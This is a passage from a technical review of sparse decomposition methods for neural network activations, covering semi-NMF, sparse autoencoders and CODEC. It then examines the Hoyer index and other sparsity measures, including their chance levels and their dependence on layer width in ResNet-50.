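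To make the modes sparse, Shafran and colleagues add a winner-take-all step, which keeps the largest p% of each mode's entries by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. They used 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and 5% for the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Unlike a multiplicative update, the least-squares update doesn't preserve zeros, so they have to repeat this step during training. Each repetition can raise the error that the preceding update minimised.

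Finally, they rescale the loadings to a fixed length and adjust the modes so that the product stays the same. Their appendix describes this as normalising the columns of Y, but only normalising the rows would work, because each row belongs to a mode and each column to a token. The main text and appendix also differ on the starting values. In the main text, the loadings start as draws from a normal distribution, which would make about half of them negative, and they would stay negative because each update multiplies them by a positive square root. In the appendix, they start as draws between 0 and 1, which is consistent with the rest of the method.

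The main experiments used only 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts. Shafran and colleagues fitted 100, 200, 300 and 400 modes, and don't know whether the method would work with thousands. More modes usually improved the concept-detection score, but in one layer of Gemma the score fell, perhaps because there were more modes than meaningful concepts. Shafran and colleagues used random starting values for simplicity and did not compare alternatives. As with NMF, different starting values may lead to different solutions, and they suggest that starting from clusters or a singular value decomposition might give better modes.

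This approach lets us see directly from the loadings which tokens each mode was built from. It also lets us decompose the modes themselves. Shafran and colleagues reduced 400 modes to 200, then 100, then 50. As the number fell, modes for single weekdays merged into broader ones for parts of the week.

### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation treats every loading as a separate unknown. A sparse autoencoder computes them all with one function. In the standard design for language models, the encoder multiplies the activations x by a weight matrix, adds a constant for each mode, and sets negative results to zero:

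z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The decoder then reconstructs the activations as Dz, usually with a constant vector added. Training adjusts W, b and D by gradient descent on many inputs. With an L1 penalty, the quantity to minimise for each input is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. A larger λ makes more loadings zero, but it also shrinks those that remain. Suppose an input is exactly three times a mode of length 1. The best loading without a penalty is 3, whereas with a penalty it minimises (3 − z)² + λz, which gives 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder would therefore report 2.5, even though 3 is the right answer.

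TopK autoencoders avoid this by keeping the K largest loadings and setting the others to zero, so training only has to minimise the squared error. If the encoder returns (0.9, 3, 0.2, 2) and K is 2, the loadings are (0, 3, 0, 2). *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as a closer approximation to an L0 constraint than an L1 penalty. It also uses the transpose of the encoder's weights as the dictionary, which halves the number of weights to train. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) makes the two matrices transposes of each other only at initialisation, and training can then change them independently. *Llama Scope* (2024), which extracted millions of modes from Llama-3.1-8B, rescales each mode to length 1 after every batch to prevent training from shrinking the loadings and enlarging the modes to compensate.

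A fixed K gives a simple token as many modes as a complicated one. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) argues that difficult tokens should get more of a shared budget. *SoftSAE* (2026) trains a small network to predict K for each input. Gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice, so the method uses a soft version of TopK in which loadings fade out gradually. The autoencoder can get around this softer limit by storing information in many tiny loadings, so towards the end of training *SoftSAE* freezes the network that predicts K and switches to exact selection.

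JumpReLU also lets the number of active modes vary. It sets loadings below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas an L1 penalty would shrink them. Training adjusts the threshold for each mode. All these designs normally produce non-negative loadings, so, like semi-NMF, they need two modes to describe opposites. *AbsTopK* (Zhu et al., 2026) allows loadings of either sign and reports that single modes can then represent contrasting concepts.

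Autoencoders also tend to have dead modes, whose loadings are zero on every input. The reconstruction error doesn't correct these modes, so they may never recover. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation* cites an autoencoder with 34 million modes, 64.7% of which were dead. Small autoencoders can have dead modes too. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 autoencoders with 100 modes each to compare them with semi-NMF. Weak sparsity constraints left the loadings dense, while strong ones killed many modes, especially in Gemma. They think further tuning could help, so their results are better evidence that small autoencoders are hard to train on little data than that semi-NMF is the better method in general.

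### The autoencoder in CODEC

Melander and colleagues fit CODEC's modes with an unusual sparse autoencoder. Its encoder has a hidden layer, so it can learn a more complicated relation between contributions and loadings than a single matrix can. NMF could also factorise the positive contributions, since they form a non-negative matrix. The autoencoder's dictionary is non-negative and has three times as many modes as the layer has channels, or 6,144 for the last block of ResNet-50. The encoder's output goes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and a hard threshold then sets loadings below 0.9 to zero. Training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the dictionary.

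The penalty therefore applies to the modes, whereas a standard autoencoder penalises the loadings. It seems to matter little, since removing it barely changed the modes. The threshold matters more. Melander and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which all lie within the sigmoid's range, so the threshold appears to act on the sigmoid's output. If so, a threshold of 0.9 makes every loading either 0 or between 0.9 and 1, which means each mode is either off or almost fully on.

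This would limit what a single mode can express. In the dog and car example, image 1 has the values (2, 1, 0, 0) and image 2, with the dog close up, has (4, 2, 0, 0). NMF describes both with one mode and loadings of 1 and 2. If loadings couldn't exceed 1, image 2 would need either its own mode or a second copy of the mode for image 1. Using several modes for one pattern could help explain why CODEC needs a dictionary wider than the layer, and why the extra modes in larger dictionaries appeared to be redundant.

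The loadings would then show which images use a mode, but very little about how strongly they use it. Ranking images by their loading on a "dog" mode would sort the active ones by differences of at most 0.1. A correlation between loadings and a class would mostly measure how often the mode is on for that class and off for the others.

One advantage of bounding the loadings with a sigmoid is that the modes don't need a fixed length. Without the bound, CODEC could reduce its penalty just by shrinking the modes and enlarging the loadings to compensate, for example by halving a mode and doubling its loading.

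CODEC's average R² in ResNet-50 was about 0.85 for both contributions and activations, and slightly higher for contributions in the intermediate layers. If the loadings are nearly binary, sums of almost fixed patterns explain most of the variance. The number of modes that CODEC reports rises with depth, and in the deeper layers it is higher for contributions than for activations. Both dictionaries had the same width, three times the number of channels, so the fit must leave some modes unused, and this width is best understood as an upper limit on the number of modes.

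Training is fast compared with computing the contributions. On the same type of graphics card, 200 passes through the data took about three minutes for an early layer of ResNet-50 and about seven minutes for the last layer. The widest layers of the vision transformer took about half an hour each.

After training, Melander and colleagues measure how much a mode contributes to the output by adding up the contributions of its strongest channels, rather than by using its loading. A channel that belongs to two modes counts in full for both, so the modes' contributions need not add up to the change in the output, even though the channels' contributions do.

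### Using gradients to choose the loadings

Ordinary autoencoders treat every error in the activations alike, whether or not it affects the output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, addressed this with gradient SAEs, which use gradients as well as activations to decide which K loadings a TopK autoencoder keeps. Suppose two modes of equal length have loadings of 5 and 1, and the output changes by 0.1 per unit of the first loading and by 2 per unit of the second. With K = 1, an ordinary TopK autoencoder keeps the loading of 5, which accounts for 0.5 of the output. Ranking the loadings by size times gradient keeps the loading of 1 instead, which accounts for 2. This makes the reconstructed activations less accurate but brings the output closer to the original.

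Olmo and colleagues found that, for a given level of sparsity, their reconstructions better preserved the network's performance when fed back into it. They also report that the modes were, on average, more effective for steering the network's output.

CODEC uses the gradient earlier than a gradient SAE does. A gradient SAE reconstructs activations, so its modes describe neurons that are active together, and the gradient only affects which modes the autoencoder uses and learns. CODEC's data already include the gradient, so its modes describe channels that increase the output together. If two channels are always active together but only one affects the chosen output, a gradient SAE can still put both in the same mode, but CODEC is unlikely to because the other channel's contribution is close to zero.

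### Applying the modes to new inputs

An autoencoder finds the loadings for a new input in a single pass through its encoder. NMF and semi-NMF have no encoder, so we have to keep the modes fixed and repeat the update for the loadings until they settle. Shafran and colleagues avoided this in their tests on new sentences by using the cosine similarity between each mode and the activations. This is quicker, but it measures each mode separately and does not divide the activity among them.

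An encoder is fast but loses some accuracy. It has to use the same weights for every input, so its loadings may not be the best ones for a particular input, even with a good dictionary. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun et al., 2026) proposes a compromise. It groups related modes to try to avoid some of these limitations, with less computation than optimising the loadings for each input.

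The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Non-negative | What it makes sparse | Number of modes | What a new input requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | modes and loadings | nothing directly | chosen by the user | refitting the loadings |
| Hoyer's projection | modes and loadings | modes, loadings or both, to a chosen index | chosen by the user | refitting the loadings |
| NMF with L0 limits (Peharz and colleagues) | modes and loadings | modes or loadings, to a maximum count | chosen by the user | refitting the loadings |
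| Semi-NMF (Shafran and colleagues) | loadings | modes, to the largest 1% or 5% of entries | chosen by the user, 100 to 400 in tests | refitting the loadings |
| Autoencoder with L1 penalty | loadings | loadings, by an amount that depends on λ | chosen by the user, usually more than the channels | one pass through the encoder |
| TopK autoencoder | loadings, with a ReLU | loadings, to K per input | chosen by the user, usually more than the channels | one pass through the encoder |
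| CODEC | modes and loadings | loadings by a threshold, modes by a penalty | up to three per channel | computing its contributions, then one pass through the encoder |

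## What does the Hoyer index measure?

The Hoyer index measures how unevenly a vector's size is spread over its entries. Hoyer used it to constrain modes and loadings, but we can also use it to score a vector we already have, such as a layer's activations on one image. For a vector with N entries, the index is

(√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1),

where L1 is the sum of the absolute values and L2 is the square root of the sum of squares. Three vectors with the same total show how it behaves:

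| Vector | L1 | L2 | L1/L2 | Hoyer index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 0.735 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Squaring gives more weight to large entries, so for a fixed L1, L2 grows as the total is concentrated in fewer entries. The ratio L1/L2 therefore falls from √N, when all entries have the same size, to 1, when only one is non-zero. The index rescales this range to run from 0 for equal sizes to 1 for a single non-zero entry. It is undefined for a vector of zeros, because L1/L2 is then 0/0.

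Geometrically, the index measures the angle θ between a vector, ignoring minus signs, and the diagonal (1, 1, ..., 1), because L1/L2 equals √N cos θ. The three vectors in the table are at 0°, 51° and 60° to the diagonal, and 60° is the largest angle possible with four non-negative entries. In three dimensions, the non-negative vectors with a given L1 and L2 norm lie on the circle where a plane meets a sphere. This circle is centred on the diagonal, and Hoyer's projection moves a mode onto it.

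The square of L1/L2 works as an effective number of active channels. If k entries are equal and the rest are zero, the square is k. For (3, 1, 0, 0), it is 1.6.

Researchers have since used the index to describe hidden units. *Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning with Spike-timing-dependent Plasticity* (2019) applies it to a network of spiking neurons that processes small photographs. Active units in this network normally suppress the others. Switching off the suppression reduced the average index from 0.869 to 0.638. We would expect a decrease if more units could respond at once.

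### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

Dozens of sparsity measures exist, and they can rank the same two vectors differently. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), Hurley and Rickard judge fifteen of them by six criteria. Four of the criteria come from economics, where Dalton had proposed them for measures of inequality. They also suit sparsity because a few entries of a sparse vector hold most of its magnitude, just as a few people in an unequal society own most of the wealth.

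We can check the Hoyer index against the criteria by starting from (0, 1, 3, 5), which has an index of 0.479:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example | New Hoyer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving some value from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | (0, 2, 3, 4) | 0.329 |
| Scaling | Multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing | (0, 2, 6, 10) | 0.479 |
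| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity | (1, 2, 4, 6) | 0.278 |
| Cloning | Joining the vector to a copy of itself changes nothing | (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | 0.370 |
| Bill Gates | Making one entry larger and larger raises sparsity | (0, 1, 3, 20) | 0.815 |
| Babies | Adding an entry of zero raises sparsity | (0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | 0.578 |

The index fails only on Cloning, where it should have stayed at 0.479. One example can show that the index fails a criterion but not that it always passes one, and Hurley and Rickard show that the five passes hold in general. The criteria also overlap. Any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and if it satisfies Cloning too, it also satisfies Babies.

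Their results for all fifteen measures are as follows:

| Measure | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Gini index | all six |
| Hoyer index | all except Cloning |
| L2/L1 | Robin Hood, Scaling, Bill Gates |
| Kurtosis | Scaling, Rising Tide, Bill Gates |
| Narrowest range that holds a set share of the entries | Scaling, Cloning, Bill Gates |
| L0 | Scaling, Babies |
| Lp norm with p between 0 and 1; tanh measure; Gaussian entropy | Robin Hood, Rising Tide |
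| L1; logarithmic measure | Rising Tide |
| L0 with a threshold | Babies |
| Lp norm with negative p | Bill Gates |
| Shannon entropy (two versions) | none |

At least two of these results look wrong. For vectors of the same length, the Hoyer index rises exactly when L2/L1 rises, so one can't satisfy Rising Tide while the other fails it. Adding 1 to every entry of (0, 1, 3, 5) lowers L2/L1 from 0.657 to 0.581, as the criterion requires. Standard Shannon entropy depends only on each entry's share of the total, so multiplying the whole vector by ten can't change it, yet the table lists it as failing Scaling. Entropy also rises as activity spreads out, so it needs a minus sign to measure sparsity, and Hurley and Rickard seem to have tested it without one. Neither problem affects the results for the Hoyer and Gini indices.

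Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index meets all six criteria. In *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity*, Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues (2016) construct a family of measures that also meet them, with the Gini index as the simplest member. When they used the family to reconstruct compressed signals, the best member depended on the type of data, its sparsity and the degree of compression. The criteria therefore don't identify a single best measure, though they can rule out poor ones.

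### How the index depends on the width of a layer

The failure on Cloning is small for layers of realistic width. Joining a vector to a copy of itself doubles L1 and multiplies L2 by √2, so L1/L2 grows by a factor of √2. √N grows by the same factor, and so does the whole numerator of the index. The denominator grows slightly more, from √N − 1 to √(2N) − 1. Cloning therefore multiplies the index by

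√2 (√N − 1) / (√(2N) − 1).

This factor is 0.77 for four channels, 0.98 for 256 and 0.99 for 2,048. Even an unlimited number of copies would lower the index of a 256-channel vector by only about 6%.

The Hoyer index fails Cloning because it gives every vector with a single non-zero entry the maximum score of 1. A clone of (4, 0, 0, 0) has two non-zero entries, so it scores less than 1. The Gini index satisfies Cloning because its maximum depends on the number of entries. It gives (4, 0, 0, 0) a score of 0.75, and adding zeros brings the score closer to 1 without reaching it. Hurley and Rickard describe Cloning as arguable for some applications, and note that both indices meet all the relevant criteria when the number of entries is fixed.

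Adding silent channels has a much larger effect. With k equal non-zero entries, the Hoyer index is

(√N − √k) / (√N − 1),

while the Gini index is 1 − k/N. For two common widths, this gives:

| Active channels | Hoyer, 256 channels | Hoyer, 2,048 channels | Gini, 256 channels | Gini, 2,048 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, equally active | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| A tenth, equally active | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

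If 20 channels are active in both a 256-channel layer and a 2,048-channel layer, the wider layer has a much higher Hoyer index, meaning it is rated as sparser. This is consistent with the Babies criterion, which requires a sparsity measure to increase when zeros are added, and 20 is a smaller share of 2,048 than of 256. But someone inspecting the active channels would have 20 to inspect in either layer. If a tenth of the channels are active in each layer instead, the index is slightly lower for the wider layer, although it has 205 active channels and the narrower one has 26.

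We can't determine from the index alone whether two layers of different widths have the same number of active channels or the same share. We can calculate the effective number of active channels, (L1/L2)², from the index H and the layer's width N as (√N − H(√N − 1))². An index of 0.77 corresponds to 20 equally active channels in a layer of 256, but to about 126 in a layer of 2,048. This matters when comparing layers in networks such as ResNet-50, whose blocks get wider with depth.

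### Other measures on the same vector

The main alternatives each keep different information about a vector:

- L0 counts the non-zero entries and ignores their size.
- L1 ignores how the total is divided, so (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both score 4.
- Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so the largest entries dominate it. Hurley and Rickard divide the sum of fourth powers by the square of the sum of squares. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* instead uses the statistical version, which measures deviations from the mean and compares the result with a bell curve.
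- Shannon entropy measures how evenly the squared values are divided. Lower entropy means a sparser vector.
- The Gini index sorts the entries by size and depends on how the total accumulates from the smallest to the largest.

Neuroscientists often use the Treves-Rolls measure, which starts from the activity fraction

a = (mean activity)² / (mean of the squared activities).

*The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* traces the Treves–Rolls measure, a, to theoretical work on how much a network can store. The measure works for binary and graded responses and assumes no particular distribution of firing rates. A small a means sparse activity. Vinje and Gallant reversed and rescaled it as (1 − a)/(1 − 1/N), so that 0 means dense activity and 1 means a single active unit. The comparison below uses their version.

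The Treves-Rolls measure, a, is closely related to the Hoyer index because both depend on the ratio L1/L2. For non-negative activity, a is (L1/L2)²/N, which equals cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the activity vector and the diagonal. The two measures therefore always rank two vectors with the same number of entries in the same order of sparsity. Their averages over many images can still give different rankings, because the Hoyer index is linear in L1/L2 while a depends on its square.

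To compare how these measures treat noise, scale and sign, we can make three changes to (3, 1, 0, 0):

| Measure | (3, 1, 0, 0) | Noise: (3, 1, 0.01, 0.01) | Scale: (30, 10, 0, 0) | Sign: (3, −1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | 4 | 4.02 | 40 | 4 |
| Kurtosis (Hurley and Rickard) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis (around the mean, minus 3) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.81 |
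| Shannon entropy, in bits | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Gini | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Treves-Rolls | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| Hoyer | 0.735 | 0.729 | 0.735 | 0.735 |

Only L1 depends on scale, which makes it a poor way to compare two layers, because one may have larger activations. The Treves-Rolls measure was designed for firing rates, which can't be negative, and it can exceed its supposed maximum of 1 when an entry is negative. We would have to take absolute values before applying it to contributions.

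The Hoyer index and other measures that ignore sign can mislead when the sign matters. Suppose four channels contribute 3, 1, −3 and −1 to a logit. The Hoyer index of all four is 0.21, but if we set the negative contributions to zero, it is 0.735. Separating positive from negative contributions can therefore raise the index considerably, even though the network has not changed.

The noise changes L0 the most, doubling it from 2 to 4. Hurley and Rickard consider L0 completely inappropriate for noisy data. A common remedy is to count only the entries above a threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold. The other measures barely change in this example, but only because it has so few quiet channels.

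Small values can add up in a wide layer. Suppose 20 of a layer's 2,048 channels have an activation of 1 and the rest are zero. Raising each of the zero channels to 0.01 lowers the Treves-Rolls measure from 0.99 to 0.96 and the Hoyer index from 0.92 to 0.82, but it lowers the Gini index from 0.99 to 0.49. The Gini index falls so far because it gives small entries a lot of weight, and the raised channels now account for half of the total activity. Hurley and Rickard wanted a measure to respond to a change in a small entry even when other entries are large. As a result, the Gini index, the only one of the fifteen measures to satisfy all their criteria, is also among the most sensitive to weak background activity.

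This sensitivity can change which of two layers counts as sparser. A layer with 200 equally active channels and no noise has a Hoyer index of 0.70 and a Gini index of 0.90. The noisy layer with 20 strong channels is therefore sparser than this one by the Hoyer index, but less sparse by the Gini index. To choose between the two results, we have to decide whether the weak activity matters.

Kurtosis has the opposite weakness, because it varies little among vectors that are only moderately sparse. For k equal non-zero entries, Hurley and Rickard's version is 1/k. Reducing the number of active channels from 256 to 20 raises it only from 0.004 to 0.05, and nearly all the remaining increase occurs as the last few channels become inactive.

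*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) argues that background activity can also distort the Treves-Rolls measure. Suppose a neuron fires at a rate of 10 for one image in a thousand and at a rate of 1 for the others. Its activity fraction is 0.93, close to the maximum of 1 for a neuron that responds equally to everything, even though it is clearly selective for one image. The Hoyer index is also misleading here, at only 0.04. If the background rate were zero, both measures would be at their sparsest values. Many channels that follow a ReLU have exact zeros, but the activation functions in most current language models leave small nonzero values.

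### Sparse across channels or across inputs

We can apply any of these measures to the columns or the rows of a data matrix. Population sparsity is the sparsity of a column, which contains every channel's activity on one input. It is high if few channels respond to that input. Lifetime sparsity is the sparsity of a row, which contains one channel's activity on every input. It is high if the channel responds to few inputs. The term "lifetime sparsity" comes from neuroscience, where researchers record a single cell's responses to many stimuli.

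In the dog and car example, the four images have population Hoyer indices of 0.66, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.19, with an average of 0.56. Image 4 has the lowest index because it activates all four channels. The lifetime indices are 0.37 for each of the two dog channels and 0.59 for each of the two car channels, with an average of 0.48. The dog channels score lower because three of the images contain a dog and only two contain a car.

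Population sparsity can be at its maximum when lifetime sparsity is 0, and vice versa. If one channel responds equally to every image and the others never respond, population sparsity is perfect, but that channel has a lifetime index of 0. If all channels respond equally to a single image and to no others, each channel has perfect lifetime sparsity, but the population index for that image is 0. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two are poorly correlated for some ways of encoding images.

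For lifetime sparsity, N is the number of inputs, so the index depends on which inputs we choose. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes. A channel that responds equally to all 50 photographs of one class and to nothing else has a lifetime Hoyer index of 0.97. If we test the same channel on only ten classes, including its own, the index falls to 0.72.

However, adding channels to a layer doesn't automatically raise their lifetime sparsity, because N in this calculation is the number of images, not the number of channels. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) reports that lifetime sparsity on the Treves-Rolls measure increased as a network grew from 2 to 2,048 hidden units. That increase must therefore come from the units' responses.

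Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, calculated the Hoyer index both ways. Grokking is when a network fits its training data early but only performs well on new data much later. In one task, the input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the network had to learn that the answer was the product of the first three. Leon trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons under different combinations of seven mechanisms inspired by biology, such as adjusting each neuron's threshold to keep it from firing too often or too rarely. The combinations that generalised fastest had much sparser activity:

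| | Fastest 15 combinations | Slowest 15 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Population Hoyer index | 0.996 | 0.801 |
| Lifetime Hoyer index | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Dead neurons | 71% | almost none |

Dead neurons, which are silent on every input, make the lifetime result hard to interpret because their index is 0/0. Leon sets the population index to 1 for an input on which every neuron is silent, and seems to have scored dead neurons the same way. They cannot have been scored 0, because the average would then be at most 0.29, which is lower than the reported value. If dead neurons score 1, the other neurons in the fastest networks have an average lifetime index of about 0.50, the same as in the slowest.

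The results for the fastest combination support this reading. In those networks, 83.3% of the neurons were dead, and the average neuron was inactive on 86.3% of inputs. The working neurons must therefore have been inactive on only about 18% of inputs. The reported lifetime index of 0.855 is hard to reconcile with that figure unless the dead neurons raised it. The fastest networks apparently had fewer working neurons, but those neurons were not more selective.

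In the same networks, counting active neurons also gives a very different result from a measure that takes the size of their activity into account. On a typical input, about 137 of the 1,000 neurons exceeded Leon's activity threshold of 0.0001, but the population Hoyer index was 0.999, which corresponds to an effective number barely above one. Nearly all the activity must have come from one neuron, with the other 136 or so only just above the threshold.

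Population and lifetime sparsity moved in opposite directions in Leon's second task, classifying noisy points from four clusters. One mechanism let the input change how strongly each neuron responded. In networks that kept 35% of their connections, switching this mechanism off lowered the population index from 0.847 to 0.709 but slightly raised the lifetime index, from 0.735 to 0.744. Dead neurons can't explain the difference, because there were none. A reported "Hoyer sparsity" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the index was calculated for each input or for each neuron.

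### The index as a training penalty

We can also train a network to have sparse activations by adding a penalty to its loss. L0 is unsuitable because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the Hoyer index has a useful gradient. A simpler penalty can be L1²/L2², which is the effective number of active channels. Lowering it raises the Hoyer index.

In *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance*, Howes, Ahmed and Alam (2026) use this penalty in networks that predict the pressure and flow inside a heat exchanger. They want the networks to run on low-power hardware, where an activation of zero saves energy because it sends no signal. They apply the penalty after each ReLU, sum it over the layers, and multiply the sum by a coefficient γ that controls the balance between sparsity and accuracy.

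They also tried an L1 penalty. A network can lower this penalty by shrinking all its activations by the same factor and enlarging the next layer's weights, just as an autoencoder can shrink its loadings and enlarge its modes. Shrinking all the activations equally doesn't change L1²/L2², so a network can lower the Hoyer penalty only by changing the relative sizes of its activations.

Gradient descent on L1²/L2² shrinks activations below L2²/L1 and enlarges those above it. For (3, 1, 0, 0), this threshold is 2.5. A step of size 0.1 applied directly to the activations would change the two non-zero values to 3.016 and 0.952. The same step on the L1 penalty would give 2.9 and 0.9, weakening the strong activation along with the weak one. Howes and colleagues say that the Hoyer penalty offers better control over sparsity for this reason. Their main result, a more than fivefold improvement in a combined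 score for speed, error and energy, compares their design with spiking neurons, so it isn't evidence that one penalty is better than the other.

Unlike the Hoyer index, the penalty does not correct for layer width. If a tenth of the channels are equally active, the penalty is about 26 in a layer of 256 channels and 205 in a layer of 2,048. A single γ would therefore put more weight on a network's wider layers. Howes and colleagues allow γ to vary between layers.

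A penalty and a measurement serve different purposes, even when they use the same formula. Howes and colleagues train with the Hoyer penalty but report the share of nonzero activations, because that share determines the energy used. Melander and colleagues measure the Hoyer index of activations and contributions in networks that were never trained to raise it, so a high value is evidence about what the network learned. In a network trained with the penalty, a high value mainly confirms that the training worked.

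Training a model for sparsity does not guarantee a higher score on every sparsity measure. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* describes models whose sparsity can fall as they learn, as measured by a threshold count and by the population and lifetime versions of the Treves-Rolls measure.

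## Does activity become sparser in deeper layers?

Melander and colleagues computed the Hoyer index across channels at each layer of ResNet-50 for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that contributions had a higher index than activations at every layer, and that the index of contributions rose with depth. They conclude that only a small subset of channels matters for each classification, and that the rise fits the common view that deeper layers are more selective.

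Repeating the measurement with a contrastive target (the top logit minus the second) gave a similar index at all layers. The result therefore holds both for what supports the network's answer and for what separates it from the runner-up.

### Sign and dimension

A channel can raise the logit at one position in an image and lower it at another. Melander and colleagues summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers the sizes of the two sums were strongly correlated, so a channel that raised the logit strongly in some places also lowered it strongly in others. The correlation weakened with depth, and late channels tended to act in one direction. The suggested explanation is that early channels respond to edges and textures, which are similar at neighbouring positions, and that opposing signs remove this redundancy. The centre and surround of a retinal cell's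 receptive field remove redundancy in a similar way.

In the last block, however, the architecture alone makes channels act in one direction. Only an averaging step and one linear layer follow it, so a channel's gradient is the same at every position. Its activations are never negative, so if the baseline activations are close to zero, all of the channel's contributions on a given image have the same sign. For example, a channel with a gradient of −2 and activations of 1 and 3 at two positions contributes −2 and −6. The same would happen in an untrained ResNet-50. In earlier blocks the gradient can change sign between positions, so a weaker correlation there is better evidence of something the network has learned.

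Melander and colleagues also measured dimensionality. They averaged the channel values over the images of each class and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. The number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance increased with depth, and it was higher for contributions than for activations.

Here too, some of the effect may not come from learning. ResNet-50's blocks widen from 256 to 2,048 channels, and 256 channels can't produce more than 256 components. With 2,048 channels and 1,000 classes, the limit is 999, and by a rough calculation, pure noise would need more than 300 components to reach 95%. The gap between contributions and activations may arise partly because each image's contributions refer to its own predicted class. The averages for two classes therefore usually involve different gradients, and would differ even if every class produced identical activations.

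### How sparse are random numbers?

An index of 0 requires every channel to have exactly the same size, so random numbers also score above 0. We can calculate how far above from the formula for the index. The chance levels that follow are such calculations, not published measurements. They assume a very wide layer whose channels are independent and follow the same distribution. The index is then

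1 − (mean size) / (root mean square).

For values drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the mean size is about 0.80 times the root mean square, so the Hoyer index is 0.20. A ReLU sets half of these values to zero, which raises the index to 0.44. Multiplying each rectified value by a gradient drawn independently from another such distribution raises the index to 0.55.

The products are sparser even though these gradients are independent of the activations. This is because multiplying by an independent gradient multiplies the ratio in the formula by the gradient's own ratio, which is 0.80 for a Gaussian gradient and can never exceed 1. Random gradients leave the index unchanged only if they are all the same size. We would therefore expect contributions to have a higher index than activations by chance, so a higher index isn't enough to show that the network relies on a small subset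 of channels.

CODEC also sums each channel over all positions before computing the index, which changes the chance levels considerably. The last block of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 = 49 positions:

| Values in each channel | Index at one position | Index after summing 49 independent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (rectified Gaussian) | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Contributions (activation times Gaussian gradient) | 0.55 | 0.21 |
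| Positive contributions, separated before summing | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Positive contributions, separated after summing | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Activations are never negative, so they can't cancel when summed. Over many positions, their sums become nearly equal across channels, and the Hoyer index falls almost to 0. Contributions of opposite sign do cancel, and their sums follow a bell curve with an index of about 0.2. Keeping only the positive sums sets half of the channels to zero and raises the index to 0.44. Discarding the negative contributions before summing instead leaves nothing to cancel, and the index drops to 0.08.

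Neighbouring positions in a photograph are similar, so realistic levels should lie between the two columns. Real channels also differ in their typical activations and gradients, which raises the index further. The figures are therefore unsuitable as thresholds for judging a measured index, but the level in every row for contributions is higher than the level for activations.

Chance could also explain part of the rise with depth, depending on which contributions enter the index. Melander and colleagues do not state whether they used each channel's net contribution or only the positive part. If they separated positive from negative contributions before summing, the chance level would be close to 0 in the first block, which has 3,136 positions, assuming the gradient varied independently from position to position. It would be about 0.45 in the last block, where the gradient is the same at every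 position. If they used net contributions, the chance level would be close to 0.2 in both blocks, so chance would not explain the rise.

The contrastive check can't distinguish learned sparsity from chance either. The difference between two Gaussian gradients is also Gaussian, so random gradients would give both targets the same index, and the trained network gives them nearly the same index too.

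### Wider blocks in ResNet-50

The comparison between contributions and activations is at least fair with respect to width, because both have the same number of channels within a layer. The comparison between layers is not, because the index also depends on a layer's width. For the standard ResNet-50, the effect is as follows:

| Blocks | Channels | Positions | Index with 20 channels equally active | Index with a tenth equally active |
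|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

If each image needed exactly 20 channels at every depth, the index would climb from 0.77 to 0.92, and we could mistake this for growing selectivity. If each image needed a tenth of the channels, the index would fall slightly. A rising index therefore means that a smaller share of the channels carries most of the contribution, but the number of important channels could be falling, constant or even growing.

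Blocks 8 to 13 offer a cleaner comparison because all six have the same width and the same number of positions, so differences in these could not explain a rise in sparsity within the group. Melander and colleagues describe the trend across the whole network and do not discuss groups of equal width separately.

### A vision transformer with constant width

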